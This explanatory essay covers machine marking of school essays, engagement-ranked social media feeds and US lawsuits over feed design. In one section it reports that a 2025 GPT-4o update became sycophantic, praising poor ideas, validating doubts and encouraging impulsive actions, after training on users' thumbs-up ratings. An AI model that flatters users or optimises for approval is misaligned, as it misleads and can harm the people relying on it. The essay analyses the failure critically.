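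The two measures can rank the same two engines in opposite orders. Suppose a human gives ten essays the marks 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3. One engine marks one of the 0s and one of the 1s a point too high, marks one of the 2s and one of the 3s a point too low, and matches the human on the other six. Its exact agreement is 60%, and its kappa is 1 − 0.4/1.7, or 0.76. A second engine matches the human on nine essays but gives a 0 to an essay the human gave a 3. Its exact agreement is 90%, but its kappa is 1 − 0.9/2.1, or 0.57. Texas requires a kappa of at least 0.7 for essays, so the first engine would pass and the second would fail.

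The Texas Education Agency published the results in *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024), a technical report on the reading and language arts tests. The engine alone marked about 72% of 9.69 million answers. In a random sample that humans also marked, kappa, a measure of agreement between markers, was between 0.86 and 0.92 for the "ideas" part of the essays, depending on the school year. But the engine and the humans gave the same mark out of six to only 49% to 59% of the essays, and their marks differed by more than a point on 7% to 13%.

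Human markers often disagree with each other too. When two of them marked ideas out of three, they gave the same mark between 60% and 69% of the time. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the engine must agree with human markers as often as they agree with one another.

Requiring a machine to agree with human markers is a sensible minimum, but meeting it doesn't show that the marks are right. If human markers underrate an unusual style, a machine that underrates it too will agree with them more often than one that marks it fairly. A machine may also match human marks by relying on features such as spelling and paragraphing, which tend to go with good writing but which pupils can learn to imitate. Joanna Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, concludes that agreement with human marks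 is not enough to show that a machine's marks are valid, and warns that pupils may learn to game the system.

The Texas agency removed essays that the engine had automatically given a zero before calculating agreement, so a high kappa is no evidence that those zeros were fair. The engine gives a zero to any essay of eight words or fewer, or one in which at least 80% of the text is copied from the test materials, and no human checks it. In the third grade, where pupils are about eight or nine, 15% of essays got a zero for one of these reasons, though many may well have deserved it.

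Texas sends at least a quarter of answers to human markers, including those where the engine's estimate of its accuracy is low. The human's mark is final. A parent who doubts a score can ask for a human to mark the answer again, but only through the school district, and there is a fee unless the score changes.

Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* reports that the Dallas school district sent back 4,600 tests for human re-scoring in 2024, and about 44% returned with a higher score. Among the third-grade tests it sent back, 85% did. The district chose which tests to send and had to pay $50 for each one that did not improve, so these figures are not error rates for the whole state. They show that many pupils had lower scores than a human marker would have given them, and that a correction depended on the district being willing to pay.

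### The teacher in Lowell

In July 2025 a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some pupils' scores on the state test, MCAS, did not fit their essays, and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, looked at three of the essays. Two scores were off, one by one point and the other by two. The third essay had scored zero out of seven, and she thought it deserved six. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com article, reports that the scoring software had wrongly scored about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, in 145 districts.

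The state's education department had chosen to use automated scoring, and its contractor, Cognia, ran it. Humans also marked 10% of the essays as a check. If those 75,000 essays were a random sample, they would have included about 140 of the faulty scores. Even if all 140 were badly wrong, they would have lowered the rate of exact agreement between human and machine scores by less than a fifth of a percentage point, so the average could easily hide an error that was disastrous for one child.

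Another safeguard did work. The department sends districts preliminary results and gives them time to report problems before the scores become final. Cognia then investigated and rescored the essays, and the department says the problem was resolved in early August. It put the errors down to a "technical issue". Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking one essay in ten might not be enough when the results matter so much.

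New Jersey introduced new state tests the following spring, with software marking most of the writing. The tests come from Cambium, which built the Texas engine. Government Technology reports that the contract is worth $58.7 million over two years and that Cambium expected humans to mark about a quarter of the answers. On the previous year's tests, software alone had scored about 90% of essays. Around 2016, a human and a machine both marked every essay, and a second human stepped in if their scores differed widely.

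One of the new tests is the state's high school exit exam. The president of New Jersey's largest teachers' union wants a person to re-mark the writing of anyone who fails it. That would use human markers where a mistake harms the pupil most. The state released the exit exam scores in August 2026 and those for younger pupils in September, according to the New Jersey Department of Education's *Spring 2026 NJGPA-A and NJSLA-A Results and Score Reports* (2026).

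### Why England still requires a human marker

Ofqual (2024) told exam bodies in September 2023 that AI may not be the only marker of a student's work for England's regulated qualifications, because its rules require human judgement. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* points to the definition of an assessor in those rules, which begins "A person". England's rule is stricter than the EU's AI Act, which classes machine marking as high-risk but does not ban it.

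Two Ofqual staff wrote in *Using AI in marking* (January 2026) that AI was "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking", but was promising for checking human markers and training new ones. Ofqual updated its policy on regulating the use of AI on 16 July 2026. Its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to the notice reproduced in *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* by BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children.

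The industry wants to move faster. In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, the e-Assessment Association argues that human markers get tired and inconsistent, and cites a project in which AI agreed with benchmark marks more than 91% of the time and passed uncertain cases to people. The Texas figures support the point about human markers, but the 91% figure is another agreement rate, with the same limits as the others.

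More accurate machine marking would not resolve Ofqual's concern about appeals. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that students should be able to ask why they got a particular mark, and that appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the main marker (Sky News, *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat*, 2026). Unlike a human examiner, who can point to the part of an answer that lost marks, an engine trained to predict an examiner's mark may offer no reason that a student could dispute. Joanna Williamson treats the question of how much human involvement accountability requires as unsettled.

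Ofqual's ban on AI as a sole marker would not have prevented the use of a formula to set grades in 2020. Its 2024 policy paper uses the term "AI" only for systems that can adapt beyond their original purpose and make decisions without a human. The 2020 formula was fixed and written by statisticians, so it doesn't meet that definition, even though it overrode teachers' judgements on more than a third of A-level grades.

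## Feeds ranked by engagement, and the claim that users choose what they see

Social media users affect what they see, unlike pupils in England in 2020, who could do nothing to change the formula that set their grades. Ranking software bases its predictions on users' past clicks and comments, so companies have argued that users share responsibility for their feeds. Facebook is the best documented case, because Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, gave thousands of internal documents to journalists and American regulators in 2021.

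### Facebook's points for comments and anger

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told his product managers to stop focusing on relevant content and help people interact more with friends and family. He cited research that passively watching video was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on the documents, reports another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook.

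The proxy for the new goal was a score called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned a post one point. An emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" earned five points, and so did a reshare without text. A significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

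A hostile comment counted for as much as a kind one. Suppose a post about a new baby gets 200 likes, ten "love" reactions and two long comments. Before any multipliers, it scores 200 + 50 + 60 = 310. A post about immigration gets 40 likes, 30 "angry" reactions and 20 long comments from people quarrelling, and scores 40 + 150 + 600 = 790.

By the company's own measures, the change worked. Tests in August 2018 showed that time on the platform had fallen, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but that the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Users found posts shared by close contacts more meaningful. But many of the users Facebook surveyed that summer felt that their feeds had got worse.

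Publishers and politicians soon learned which posts scored well. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had gone from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and attributed this to the new ranking. Other Facebook staff found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

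Facebook's data scientists traced part of the problem to a boost for posts that were likely to draw comments and shares further down a chain of reshares. In spring 2020 the company reduced this boost for civic and health information, after early tests showed that this limited false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change. She wrote in a memo that he was willing to test it, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had adopted MSI as a stand-in for users' well-being, and Zuckerberg was now using it to decide whether to launch a change meant to protect them.

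*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article, traces the emoji weights back to 2017, when Facebook made each reaction worth five likes. One employee warned that favouring "controversial" posts could bring in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible." In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

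Facebook had by then cut the weight of every reaction to that of four likes. Staff proposed lower weights for the reactions most common on harmful posts, but the company dropped the worldwide plan at the last minute because it was reluctant to treat emotions differently. In 2020 it cut the weight of all reactions to one and a half likes. That September it cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity did not fall.

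Reason (2021) objects that "love" originally had the same weight as "angry" and that people used it far more, 11 billion times a week compared with 429 million. This is a fair answer to the claim that Facebook set out to promote anger, but a weaker defence of what the company did after 2019, when it had measured the effect and kept the weight.

Setting "angry" to zero was also the easier fix. If comments were still worth 30 points in the example above, the baby post would score 280 under the new weights and the immigration post 640.

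Some effects surprised even the engineers. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Facebook usually demoted a harmful post by halving its score, which still left a post with a score that high far above the average.

### The weights that X publishes

Outsiders know Facebook's weights only from leaks, but X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its ranking code. In 2023 a like counted half as much as a retweet and a reply 27 times as much, according to *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The new code X released in January 2026 left out the weights, as VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* noted. X added them on 13 August, when copying a post's link counted 40 times as much as a like, according to Antipov's *Копирование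 ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026).

The weights have changed several times since. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an X user's reading of a release from around the end of November, gives these values:

| Predicted action | Points | Equivalent in likes |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the link | 20 | 28 |
| Reply between people who follow each other | 20 | 28 |
| Sending the post by direct message | 5 | 7 |
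| Following the author | 4 | 6 |
| Like | 0.708 | 1 |
| Click | 0.274 | 0.4 |
| Bookmark | 0 | 0 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | −44 |
| "Not interested" | −55.72 | −79 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | −83 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −331 |

These points are weights on predicted probabilities, so a 1.3% chance of a "not interested" response lowers a post's score as much as a guaranteed like would raise it.

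On X, a reply between people who follow each other is worth about as many likes as a significant comment was on Facebook in 2018. The main difference is X's large penalties. Facebook's ranking also used some negative signals, but its MSI points only rewarded interaction. X has raised its penalty for "not interested" from 43.2 points in August to 55.72.

X also labels posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and its code describes removing the points those posts would earn from such responses. Mick could not confirm that this was in force, because one switch is missing from the public code. Another measure, which was switched off, would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70% if they drew more than seven reposts per hundred likes or far more link clicks than usual, a pattern that X calls "negativity". Anyone can now see that X has this option and has not used it, whereas the public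 learned of Facebook's rejected fixes only through a leak.

According to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*, X's head of product, Keith Coleman, said the company wanted people to audit and criticise the code. But the weights alone don't show what will reach the top of a feed, because that also depends on the model's predictions. Researchers quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* considered the published code of limited use because it was unclear what data the model relied on. Faults can also affect what appears in a feed. In July 2026 X fixed one that may have filled feeds with posts from accounts people didn't follow, according to MediaPost's *X* (2026).

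### "It takes two to tango"

Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, made the best-known case for shared responsibility in *You and the Algorithm* (2021). He complained that critics portray users as "powerless victims". In the full essay, which SmartCompany republished, he compares a feed to a dinner that a couple make together. One buys the ingredients, choosing only things they like, and the other decides what to cook. In the same way, users choose their friends, pages and groups, and the software ranks the resulting posts.

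He also argues that Facebook has no interest in extreme content, because advertisers don't want to appear beside it. The 2018 change cut time on the site by 50 million hours a day, and a company that cared only about attention would be unlikely to have made it. Polarising material also circulates on WhatsApp and Signal, which have no ranking software.

As the point about messaging apps shows, people spread such material without a ranker's help, but a ranker could still increase the spread. Clegg's claim that Facebook's systems "are not designed to reward provocative content" is hard to reconcile with the points used in its ranking. The company had set the weight on anger to zero only six months earlier, and the previous spring Zuckerberg had put MSI ahead of a fix for divisive posts.

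Clegg concedes that Facebook's decision makers set the parameters, and that users, unlike the couple making dinner, have little insight into how their choices affect the result. For example, Zuckerberg once encouraged users to press the "angry" button to show that they disliked something, when pressing it made Facebook show them more of the same. Those users took part in the ranking, but they can hardly share responsibility for a choice that the company treated as the opposite of what they meant.

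*Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's Myth of the Empowered User*, published in Tech Policy Press, criticizes Clegg's assumption that people make informed, rational decisions online. A more precise version of this objection comes from economics.

### When a click is not a preference

Companies that rank by engagement assume that people's behaviour shows what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, instead model a user as having two sets of preferences. On impulse, the user wants the next item if it is tempting enough. On reflection, the user weighs the item's value against other uses of the time. The user keeps scrolling whenever the impulse is strong, and decides on reflection whether to go on only when it is weak.

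As a simplified example, suppose each post in a feed takes a woman a minute, which she values at 1. The first ten posts are worth 2 each to her and the rest are worth nothing, so on reflection she would stop after ten, with a net gain of 10. But after the tenth post, and after each one that follows, there is a probability *p* that she views another on impulse. On average she sees *p*/(1 − *p*) extra posts, each of which reduces her net gain by 1.

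| Feed | *p* | Posts seen on average | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 11 | 9 |
| More tempting | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| More tempting still | 0.95 | 29 | −9 |
| Twenty good posts instead of ten | 0.50 | 21 | 19 |

A company that measures only the number of posts seen would count all three changes as improvements, and the change that harms her would score highest. The company would make the same mistake even if it wanted to help her, because the second and fourth feeds produce almost the same engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues show that whether more engagement is good for users depends on what the company changed to get it.

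In their model, the user still has some responsibility, because her considered judgement decides whether she opens the app at all, and she can delete it if she expects it to leave her worse off. But deleting the app doesn't show the company which posts she regretted. The company is better placed to find that out, for example by asking users which posts were worth their time, as Clegg says Facebook does.

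### What changes when the ranking changes

Experiments can partly separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of users' own choices. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They compared the tweets that Twitter's ranking put at the top of each person's feed with those that person would have seen in a chronological feed, and asked participants about both.

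Of the political tweets the ranking selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 38%. Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but not the political ones, so the ranking was adding anger that people didn't want. But about half of the political tweets in the chronological feeds were angry too. The ranking is not to blame for that anger, which reflects whom people follow and what those accounts post.

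The researchers also ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may have given people more posts from their own side. Ranking by stated preferences instead of clicks changes the objective, but it leaves open whether people should get everything they ask for.

Before the 2020 American election, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, let academics change users' feeds. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on more than 23,000 consenting users on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Some got a chronological feed for three months, while the others kept the usual one. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw about half as much uncivil content but over two-thirds more content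 from untrustworthy sources. The researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political knowledge.

A companion experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. They saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about the news afterwards, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. These results count against the claim that Facebook's ranking was polarising its users during those months. They provide little evidence about the effects of earlier years of ranking, or about how parties write their posts when every other user still has the ranked feed. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) also noted that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment, so the feed used for comparison differed somewhat from the normal one.

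More recent work on X has found that ranking affects attitudes. For *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues built a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds without the company's cooperation. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic measures, and the extension moved them up or down. The experiment followed 1,256 participants for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder. The change is small, but the researchers compare it to about three years of change in these feelings in the United States. Participants had not chosen new friends or interests, so the difference came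 from the ranking.

Another experiment suggests that the ranking and the user's choices are hard to separate. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions on some issues, such as the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Their party allegiance and their hostility to the other side did not change significantly. People who switched the other way showed no comparable shift back.

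The likely reason is that the algorithmic feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking was turned off. Clegg counts the accounts a person follows as the user's contribution to the feed, but this evidence suggests that users followed some of them because the algorithm had recommended them. This may also explain why Meta's users changed so little when they lost the ranked feed, since they kept the friends and pages they had gathered under it.

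Bonk (2026), in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, reported on a further study, in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. In August 2026 the study found that X's ranking favours posts that provoke anger and that this affects Democrats more than Republicans. Someone who stops to argue with a post she hates may therefore get more posts like it, although she has in a sense "chosen" them.

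### How far users can steer

Users can take on more responsibility only if they have controls that work. Facebook has long had a chronological feed, but Clegg admitted that it "hasn't always been easy to find". In 2021 the company added a bar for switching feeds and a list of favourite accounts whose posts rank higher. X shows the algorithmic feed by default, and users have to switch away from it by hand, as Leibniz-HBI notes. EU law also requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. But most people leave defaults alone, so whoever sets them still decides what most users see.

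Buttons for rejecting content can do less than they appear to. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) tested YouTube's buttons with 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension. Pressing "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations compared with doing nothing, and removing a video from the viewing history prevented 29%. "Dislike" prevented 12% and "Not interested" 11%. People who kept pressing "Not interested" were rejecting videos the way YouTube asked them to, but still got most of the recommendations they were trying to avoid.

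X's heavy penalty for "not interested" should give its users more influence. But a user can only reject posts one at a time, after seeing them, and the company can change the penalty in its next release.

Other controls leave the ranking unchanged and remove the features that keep people scrolling. Purpose Mode is a browser extension that lets people switch off features such as infinite scroll, some of which are also at issue in American lawsuits over feed design. In a small study, people's daily use of the sites fell by about 21 minutes when these features were off. The participants had volunteered to try such a tool, so other users might respond less. But the result fits the idea that they would not have chosen some of their usual scrolling on reflection. It also shows that people can limit their own use when given the means, which here came from researchers, not the platforms.

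### An assistant that learned to flatter

Chatbot developers can make the same mistake with users' ratings. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the assistant noticeably sycophantic. It praised poor ideas, and OpenAI later said that it had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

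Developers train such a model partly by reinforcement learning, in which software scores its answers and adjusts it to produce more answers like those that score well. The score usually combines several signals, much as a feed's ranking combines predicted clicks and comments. OpenAI (2025) explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* that the update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, along with other changes, had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

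OpenAI did not try to blame the users who pressed thumbs-up. Each had judged a single answer, perhaps sincerely, and none had asked for an assistant that would flatter everyone. Only OpenAI could see the ratings together and decide how much they should count.

Some expert testers had also warned OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company's standard evaluations looked good, the users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it, and the pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' response over the testers' doubts. It later called this "the wrong call" and said that in future it would hold back a model over such behaviour problems even if A/B tests looked good.

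## Courts on the design of Instagram, YouTube and other feeds

OpenAI admitted its mistake and began withdrawing the flattering update within three days. Social media companies have mostly denied that their feeds harm people, so American families, schools and states have taken them to court. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the first social media addiction case to reach a jury. In November New York's highest court threw out claims that such companies had helped cause a mass shooting.

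### From harmful posts to harmful design

Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else posted. If a Facebook user libels a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but not Meta. Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* traces the law to a defamation case, which made legislators fear that one user's libel could bankrupt a service. Services at that time mostly stored and displayed posts. Now that software decides which posts each person sees, courts have had to ask whether recommending a post is part of publishing it.

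The US Supreme Court decided two cases in 2023 about platforms' liability for terrorist attacks. In Gonzalez v. Google, the family of a woman whom Islamic State gunmen killed in Paris argued that YouTube had recommended the group's videos. In Twitter v. Taamneh, relatives of a man who died in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub accused Twitter of aiding terrorism. The court ruled unanimously that Twitter had not aided the attack by hosting Islamic State material and suggesting it to users. It then declined to decide whether Section 230 applied in Gonzalez, because in its view the complaint stated "little, if any, plausible claim for relief" (Etemad and Ellis, 2023, *A Look At Section 230 After High Court's Refusal To Clarify*).

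The next year the court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could moderate posts. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), it said that a platform makes editorial choices when it removes or demotes posts under its own standards, and that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects those choices. But the majority said in a footnote that it was not addressing feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether the same protection would cover an algorithm that just shows people whatever it predicts they will like.

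A federal appeals court in Philadelphia soon relied on Moody to let a lawsuit against TikTok continue. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson had died attempting a "blackout challenge" after TikTok recommended a video of it to her, and her mother sued. The judges reasoned in Anderson v. TikTok (2024) that if a curated feed is the platform's own speech, then so was this recommendation, and Section 230 shields platforms only from liability for other people's speech.

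Another line of cases avoided the question of whose speech a recommendation is. In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), which followed a fatal car crash, the plaintiffs argued that Snapchat encouraged dangerous driving through its rewards and a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a company's duty to design a reasonably safe product was separate from its role as a publisher, according to R Street's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*. A driver could speed to get a higher number on the filter without seeing anyone else's post.

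Families suing over feeds took the same approach. They objected less to particular posts than to features such as infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts, and autoplay, which starts the next video without a click. In October 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California state cases, let the families' negligence claims proceed. The Star's *Kids suing social media over addiction find a win amid losses* (2023) reports that she contrasted "unsophisticated minors" with companies that "exercised total control over how their platforms functioned".

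### Which features the jury could consider

The first plaintiff to go to trial was a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and said that compulsive use had contributed to her anxiety, depression, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia (a distorted view of her appearance). TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial, leaving Meta and Google as the defendants.

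Both companies asked the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) to rule for them without a trial. Meta argued that infinite scroll had only led K.G.M. to view posts, and that any harm came from the posts themselves. Judge Kuhl disagreed in an order of 5 November 2025. She wrote that a feature that drives someone to keep viewing harmful content can itself cause harm, and that the company is not immune just because the harm would not have happened without the content. K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll hurt her and that YouTube's autoplay contributed to her addiction. Kuhl left it to a jury to decide whether these features had caused her injuries.

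Meta also pointed out that K.G.M. used Instagram rather than Facebook because she preferred the content there. Kuhl answered that K.G.M.'s reason for starting might be relevant, but that there was also evidence about the features that kept her using it. Economists similarly distinguish a user's considered decision to open an app from the impulse to keep scrolling.

Accounts of the trial disagree about whether the companies could be held liable for their recommendation algorithms. Meta had asked Kuhl to rule that Section 230 and the First Amendment barred any claim about recommended content. She refused in November because California judges cannot use that kind of motion to decide only part of a claim. Courthouse News' *Landmark social media addiction trial heads to jury* lists "algorithms" among the possible grounds for liability. But Calvert (2026), in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media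 Verdict is Troubling*, quotes the jury instruction, which ruled out liability for "recommending any third-party content" and required the harm to come from a feature or activity that was part of the platform's design or operation.

| Feature or activity | Could jurors hold a company liable for it? |
|---|---|
| Infinite scroll and autoplay | Yes, according to both accounts |
| Notifications, likes and beauty filters | Yes, according to Courthouse News |
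| Letting other people's posts appear, including bullying | No, according to both accounts |
| Recommending other people's posts | No, under the instruction that Calvert quotes |

The instruction is better evidence than a reporter's summary of the judge's rulings, though the two may conflict less than they seem to. K.G.M.'s lawyers described the recommendation engine as part of a design that kept her watching, and jurors may well have considered it as background, even though they could not make Meta pay for recommending a post. The verdict therefore does not establish that a company is liable for the weights in its ranking formula, and the jurors did not have to say which features they blamed.

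### The verdict and K.G.M.'s home life

On 25 March 2026, after a month-long trial and nine days of deliberation, the jury found against Meta and Google, though not unanimously. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta, jurors answered yes to every question. They found that Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, knew or should have known of a danger to minors, and failed to warn them. They also found that the negligence and the failure to warn were each substantial factors in harming K.G.M. They gave the same answers about Google in the *Verdict Form* for YouTube.

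For the jurors, it was enough that Meta should have known its design was likely to be dangerous to a minor who used it in a foreseeable way. They did not have to decide whether anyone at the company had foreseen what would happen to K.G.M. in particular. K.G.M.'s evidence included internal documents in which executives discussed the addictive effects of their products on children, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026).

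Much of the defence concerned K.G.M.'s family. Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, asked the jury, "If you took Instagram away, would anything be different?" He played a recording of K.G.M.'s mother screaming at her, and said that most of K.G.M.'s medical records concerned her difficult relationships with her parents and sister. The sister had attempted suicide when K.G.M. was young, and had been hospitalised with an eating disorder before K.G.M.'s body dysmorphia began. K.G.M. testified that the recording was out of context, and that she was "being dramatic" in some of her posts about her mother.

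Google argued that K.G.M. was not addicted to YouTube. Its lawyer, Luis Li, said her use had peaked when she was eight and had faded by the time the company introduced many of the features at issue, including autoplay. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, said that YouTube had been her "gateway" to other platforms. He also cited an emergency room record stating that she had become suicidal because her mother took her phone away.

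Schmidt's evidence could explain much of the plaintiff's distress without clearing Meta. Thomson Reuters (2026) points out that a company can be liable in negligence without being the only cause of an injury. A child from a troubled home might be depressed anyway, and an app she cannot stop using might make her more depressed. Li's point about dates was a stronger defence, because a feature cannot harm someone who stopped using the product before the feature existed. But this defence did not cover every feature, and jurors still found YouTube partly responsible.

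The jurors set K.G.M.'s compensation at $3 million, of which Meta owed 70% ($2.1 million) and YouTube 30% ($900,000). The court's *Verdict Form* on damages had lines for only these two companies, and their shares had to add up to 100%. Jurors could have cleared both companies by deciding that K.G.M.'s family explained her condition. But once they found the companies liable, the form gave them no way to assign a share to her mother, TikTok, Snap or K.G.M. herself.

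The jury also found that both companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud" and added $3 million in punitive damages, for a total of $6 million. "We wanted them to feel it," one juror told reporters, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The punitive award is closer to moral blame than compensation usually is.

On 9 June Kuhl refused to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. She wrote that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). The companies appealed in July.

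The verdict may be overturned on appeal. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University who has long defended Section 230, said in Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Jury Verdicts Ignite Internet Free Speech Debates* that such trials could "get entirely vaporized" on appeal. Even if the verdict stands, the roughly 1,600 other plaintiffs will each have to prove what caused their own injuries. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board noted that most children who use social media have no severe problems. That is a fair reason not to treat K.G.M. as typical, but a product can be negligently designed even if it harms only a minority of its users.

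### When the user harms someone else

K.G.M. said that her own use of the platforms had harmed her, whereas the Buffalo plaintiffs sued over violence by another user. In May 2022 a white gunman who had absorbed racist conspiracy theories online killed ten Black people and wounded three others at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and victims' relatives sued companies including Meta, Google and Reddit, arguing that the companies had built platforms to promote extreme content and encourage compulsive use, and had helped to radicalise him.

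In July 2025 a state appeals court dismissed the lawsuits by three votes to two. Goldman's *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting* describes the majority's holding that Section 230 and the First Amendment both defeated the claims. The majority reasoned that if recommending a post is publishing someone else's speech, Section 230 protects it, and if it is the company's own speech, the First Amendment does.

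The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, upheld the dismissal by four votes to three on 23 November 2026, but mostly for a different reason. For Meta, Google and Reddit, the majority relied on proximate cause instead of Section 230. It held that the plaintiffs had failed to allege a link between conduct and harm that was direct and foreseeable enough for the law to impose liability. The majority found that the shooting was not a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of how the companies had designed their platforms, and was extraordinary enough to break the chain of causes. Peltz (2026), in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, notes that the court upheld the dismissal of claims against Amazon, which owns the streaming service Twitch, and several other services because the plaintiffs had never said which features of those services were addictive.

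Judge Caitlin Halligan supplied the fourth vote and wrote a separate opinion. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, reports that she agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged that the products were addictive and wrongfully designed. She had "little doubt" that a young user could plead a sufficient link between a platform's design and harm to their own mental health. But the gunman had planned his attack in detail, and she knew of no case in which a court had held that provocative content was the proximate cause of a violent crime. She also worried that liability would "sweep broadly, to say the least" if it required only a correlation between social media use and one user's crime. The complaints also relied partly on the racist content, which made it harder to treat them as claims about design alone.

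Judge Jenny Rivera, writing for the three dissenters, would have let the claims against Meta, Google and Reddit continue. The dissenters pointed to the gunman's diary, in which he called himself an online "addict" and wrote that his mental health had "seriously degraded". At this stage the judges had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so the dissenters needed to find only that the families' case was strong enough to go forward.

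The majority's view depends on how specifically a company must foresee a harm. Nobody at Meta could have predicted this attack by this man. But if the families were right that the companies engineered their platforms to promote extreme content, violence by some user may have been foreseeable. Halligan's worry about sweeping liability is the better argument for the result. Platforms have so many users that some will commit terrible crimes whatever the design, so a court would need a way to identify the crimes the design caused.

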